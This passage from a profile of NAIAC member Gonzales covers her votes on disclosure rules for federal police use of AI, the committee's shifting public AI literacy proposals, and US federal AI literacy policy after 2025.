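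The committee gave no reasons, but it was not denying that AI could cause a catastrophe. Two signers of the extinction statement, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had briefed the members in August. NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), from the same month as the statement, called the potential dangers of unchecked AI development "vast". The committee presumably worried that talk of extinction would use up limited attention.

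That worry is reasonable about Congress, which has little time for hearings, but less so about the public. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about AI's present harms. Some measures also help with both kinds of risk. In November 2023 the committee proposed a system for reporting harmful incidents, which could reveal a biased hiring tool as well as a dangerous new model.

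No published vote or remark connects Gonzales to the statement, and NIST lists it as non-decisional. She may well have agreed with it, but this is a guess based on her comments that year, which were about loans, jobs and chatbots.

### Four votes on police use of AI

Gonzales's clearest recorded positions are her February 22, 2024, votes on four texts from the law enforcement subcommittee. Two of the texts concern the public inventories where federal agencies list their uses of AI. The results below are from NAIAC's minutes, with "approve" and "approve with edits" counted together.

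| Text | What it would change | Gonzales | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcommittee roadmap | Sets the subcommittee's agenda and classifies police uses of AI and the legal and ethical questions they raise | Approve with edits | 19 for, 5 absent or silent |
| Narrower exception for "common commercial products" | Agencies could not leave out a police use that affects rights or safety just because the tool is widely sold | Approve | 18 for, 1 recused, 5 absent or silent |
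| Narrower exception for "sensitive law enforcement" | Agencies could leave out a use only if disclosure would substantially undermine investigations or endanger people, and the agency's chief AI officer would have to approve | Approve with edits | 16 for, 1 recused, 7 absent or silent |
| Public use policies | Agencies would have to write a policy for every high-risk police tool and publish it if the tool is in the inventory | Approve with edits | 15 for, 8 absent or silent |

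The proposal on commercial products replaced a test of how common a tool is with a test of how an agency uses it. Under the existing exception, an agency that bought face recognition as an ordinary software subscription might have left it out of its inventory, even though a false match can lead to an arrest. Members accepted that agencies might one day have too much to report as more products include AI, but did not consider this a problem yet.

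The members changed the text on use policies during the debate, after David Danks, a professor of data science and philosophy, pointed out that requiring agencies to publish every policy conflicted with the exception for sensitive tools. They agreed that agencies should write a policy for each high-risk tool but keep it private if the tool is exempt. Liz O'Sullivan asked whether prosecutors should have to tell defendants that AI had helped build the case against them. The subcommittee left that question for possible later work, so a defendant could learn that an agency owns a tool without learning that the agency had used it on her.

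All three recommendations cover only federal agencies, while most American policing is local.

The minutes contain no comment from Gonzales on any of the four texts. Her plain "approve" on commercial products probably means little, because the only edit the minutes mention for that text is a clearer title. Her remarks in 2023 were mostly about education and voluntary steps by companies, but with these votes she also supported binding disclosure duties, though only for the government.

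### Literacy in the committee's second year

At the same February meeting, the education group promised "more prescriptive recommendations" in its second year, based on the education provisions of President Biden's October 2023 order on AI and on the new AI Safety Institute at NIST. NIST's list of the committee's work up to January 21, 2025, includes no later recommendation on public literacy, so the group apparently did not finish the promised recommendations.

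NAIAC's Year Two report of May 2024 summarized the proposed campaign in one paragraph. It also listed nine cases in which the White House had acted in line with the committee's advice, such as the appointment of chief AI officers at federal agencies, but none of the nine was a public literacy campaign. The report included the argument for a rights-based approach that Janet Haven and three other members had made in their signed statement.

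The timing partly explains this, since most of the nine cases come from Biden's order, which he signed two weeks before the meeting where the committee took up the literacy text. But NAIAC also noted in the report that the White House had carried out a later recommendation, made in December 2023, for an AI Safety Institute. It added no such note to the literacy campaign. The note on the institute is weak evidence of influence, because the Commerce Department had announced the institute in November, before the committee recommended it.

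In July 2024 the committee held three more listening sessions with community leaders. Gonzales was one of six members present on July 10, according to NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Listening Session Minutes* (2024). The five speakers mostly asked for rules and enforcement:

- Amalea Smirniotopoulos of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund wanted agencies to choose less discriminatory AI models even if they work slightly less well.
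- Aurum Linh of the Algorithmic Justice League wanted people to be able to opt out of biometric technology, and wanted support for outside auditors.
- Maria Town of the American Association of People with Disabilities wanted human input into any government decision made with AI.

Susan Scott Parker, an adviser on disability and employment, suggested that AI products carry "buyer beware" warnings until regulation catches up, which was the closest anyone came to public education. One member asked how to deal with harms that stay hidden from the communities they affect. The question is close to Gonzales's interests, but the minutes attribute questions only to "members", so any of the six could have asked it.

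### The advice to the Trump administration

The committee had a draft of its advice ready on January 22, 2025, two days after Donald Trump returned to office. It met online for an hour on January 28 and set aside 50 minutes to debate and vote on the draft, according to NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee DRAFT Agenda* (2025). The draft's ten priorities were the workforce, awareness and literacy, education, science, health, government, small business and nonprofits, governance, "AI for the American people", and law enforcement.

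NAIAC wrote that it had developed the recommendations to align with the administration's stated priorities, and it cited several of Trump's first-term orders in support. It also wrote, incorrectly, that Trump had signed the act that created the committee. He vetoed the defense bill that contained the act, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021. The committee still asked for more money for the AI Safety Institute and cited the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, both from the Biden years.

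FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025) reports that the committee approved the draft and that Gonzales was the lead member on the literacy item. She told the meeting that the campaign was meant "simply to raise curiosity and hopefully to lower fear", and that the White House would act as a convener. FedScoop did not report individual votes, but her remarks leave little doubt that she supported the item, and they connect her to the campaign more directly than anything in the 2023 text.

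The proposal had changed a good deal in fourteen months.

| | November 2023 | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The public is not ready for AI, and some groups know much less about it | Low literacy and fear are barriers to wide adoption |
| Meaning of AI literacy | Basic understanding of benefits, risks and opportunities | "Familiarity with and adoption of AI" |
| Audience | Priority for college students, workers, underrepresented communities and adults in exposed jobs | All Americans, with special attention to women and underrepresented communities |
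| Money | A voluntary company fund, reclassified grants, perhaps new revenue | Possible expansion of existing federal digital literacy money |
| Opening step | A partnership modeled on Biden's digital equity campaign | A White House summit on AI literacy |

The new definition matters most because it makes adoption part of literacy. The 2023 text had already mixed understanding with acceptance, but this goes further. Under the new definition, a shop owner who studies an AI tool and sensibly decides against it counts as less literate than one who buys it without reading the terms. NAIAC also treated fear as an obstacle without asking how much of it is justified. It mentioned "multiple studies" of low awareness and adoption but named none.

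It is unclear how far this reflects Gonzales's own views. The committee was writing for an administration that wanted faster adoption, so adoption was a natural argument for the campaign. But she had already linked understanding to adoption in her 2023 podcast interview.

The 2023 text relied on a Biden order on racial equity to support the campaign. Trump revoked Biden's racial equity orders on January 20, 2025. The draft of January 22 no longer relies on such an order, but it still twice asks for particular attention to underrepresented communities.

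For the summit, NAIAC proposed inviting people from its 2023 and 2024 listening sessions, along with philanthropic leaders and federal agencies. The 2023 sessions included a separate one on June 27 with seven union representatives, among them Rob Weil of the American Federation of Teachers. Many of the proposed invitees had asked the committee for enforceable rules, but the summit would have been about a campaign.

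### What became of the committee

Gonzales's term ended in April 2025, as did those of all the other remaining original members. According to NAIAC's web page in January 2025, only four members had terms that ran longer, to September 2027: Angie Cooper, Christopher Howard, Aneesh Chopra and Beth Cobert, a former acting director of the federal personnel office. Nothing indicates that Gonzales received a second term.

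The committee survived, at least on paper. The Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees* shows that the department closed fourteen discretionary committees in February 2025 and that four more ended that September. It still lists NAIAC and does not mark it as terminated. Congress created NAIAC by law, which makes it harder to close than a committee the department set up at its own discretion.

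NIST (2025) included NAIAC in a call for nominations in April, the month the first terms ended. The law firm Akin (2025) reported in its August and September newsletter that NIST was seeking members. In its notice, NIST told candidates that they might advise on topics in Trump's AI Action Plan, "including AI innovation, AI infrastructure, and international AI diplomacy and security". The notice still included education in its general description of the committee's work, but did not single out public literacy as a topic.

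Within three months of the vote on Gonzales's proposal, most of the members who had voted for it were no longer on the committee. As of July 22, 2026, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page listed no upcoming meetings and offered members' names only on request, so it is unclear who was on the committee or whether it was doing any work.

### Federal policy on AI literacy since 2025

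The new administration took up AI literacy, starting with schools. On April 23, 2025, Trump signed an order on AI education for young people. It created a White House task force and a national AI challenge for students, and directed agencies to support teacher training and work with companies and nonprofits on teaching materials. It also directed the Labor Department to expand AI apprenticeships. Apart from the apprenticeships, the order mainly helped schoolchildren, who Gonzales had said at Brookings were already getting a lot of investment.

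The AI Action Plan of July 2025 did more for workers. It directed the departments of Labor, Education and Commerce and the National Science Foundation to make AI skills a core objective of their existing education and workforce funding. This resembles NAIAC's 2023 idea of reclassifying grants and has the same weakness. The plan also called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's framework for managing AI risks, which is hard to reconcile with the committee's emphasis on underrepresented communities.

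The Labor Department then issued an AI Literacy Framework, a guide for people who design training. The Department of Labor defined AI literacy as "a foundational set of competencies" for using and evaluating AI responsibly, mainly generative AI. This is closer to the definitions that NAIAC quoted in 2023 than to the committee's own. The department divided the content into five areas:

- understanding what AI is and how it works, including why it can be confidently wrong
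- exploring how people use it at work
- directing it, for example with clear instructions and relevant context
- evaluating what it produces
- using it responsibly, for example by keeping confidential data out of it

This is a far more specific curriculum than anything NAIAC wrote about the campaign. The department also recommended hands-on practice with real tasks over abstract explanation, whereas the committee's own definition centered on plain explanation. Practice is probably the better way to teach people to catch a chatbot's mistakes.

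But the department mostly treats workers as people who use AI. Its five areas give them little help when an employer, landlord or lender uses AI to judge them. Gonzales's loan example was about this kind of use, as was much of what community groups told the committee.

The department also plans to work with the companies that signed a White House pledge to provide free AI education resources. NAIAC had wanted company support too, but not for training on the companies' own products. Free lessons from those companies could easily become that kind of training.

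These similarities do not show that the committee influenced the policy. The Department of Labor says its framework helps carry out the AI Action Plan and the broader America's Talent Strategy, and credits input from employers, training providers and state and local agencies. By 2025 many groups were promoting AI literacy, and the administration had its own reasons to do so because it wanted more AI use.

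In the January 2025 draft, NAIAC suggested building the campaign on digital literacy money from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency. The Digital Equity Act provided much of this money. That May, Trump called the act unconstitutional and the department began ending grants under it, so community nonprofits lost a likely source of funds for local teaching.

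The closest match to the committee's proposal was a bill that Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, introduced in 2024 and again in 2025. It would have the commerce secretary run a public awareness campaign on AI. Like NAIAC, the senators wanted to reach the general public, not only students and workers.

### Gonzales after the committee

Gonzales has continued to make the same case outside government, including on EqualAI's podcast *In AI We Trust?*, which Miriam Vogel co-hosts. There she discussed basic AI literacy in marginalized communities as a way to prevent an "AI divide". According to EqualAI's summary, she emphasized overcoming fear and understanding AI's effects on jobs and small businesses, and warned that the "window" of opportunity would close.

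Her later speaker biography for a summit held by PowerToFly, a recruitment company, describes her work with members of Congress and California legislators to promote AI literacy in their communities. It also reports that "thousands" of people have received AIandYou's introductory training, but does not show what they learned. In 2025, the group Women in AI named her its AI Social Impact Leader of the Year for North America.

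The same biography describes Gonzales as a co-author of the literacy recommendation, which the committee's own text does not confirm, and wrongly dates it to 2024. It also calls her an adviser to the "Transition Team", but the committee voted on its advice eight days after Trump took office and the transition ended.
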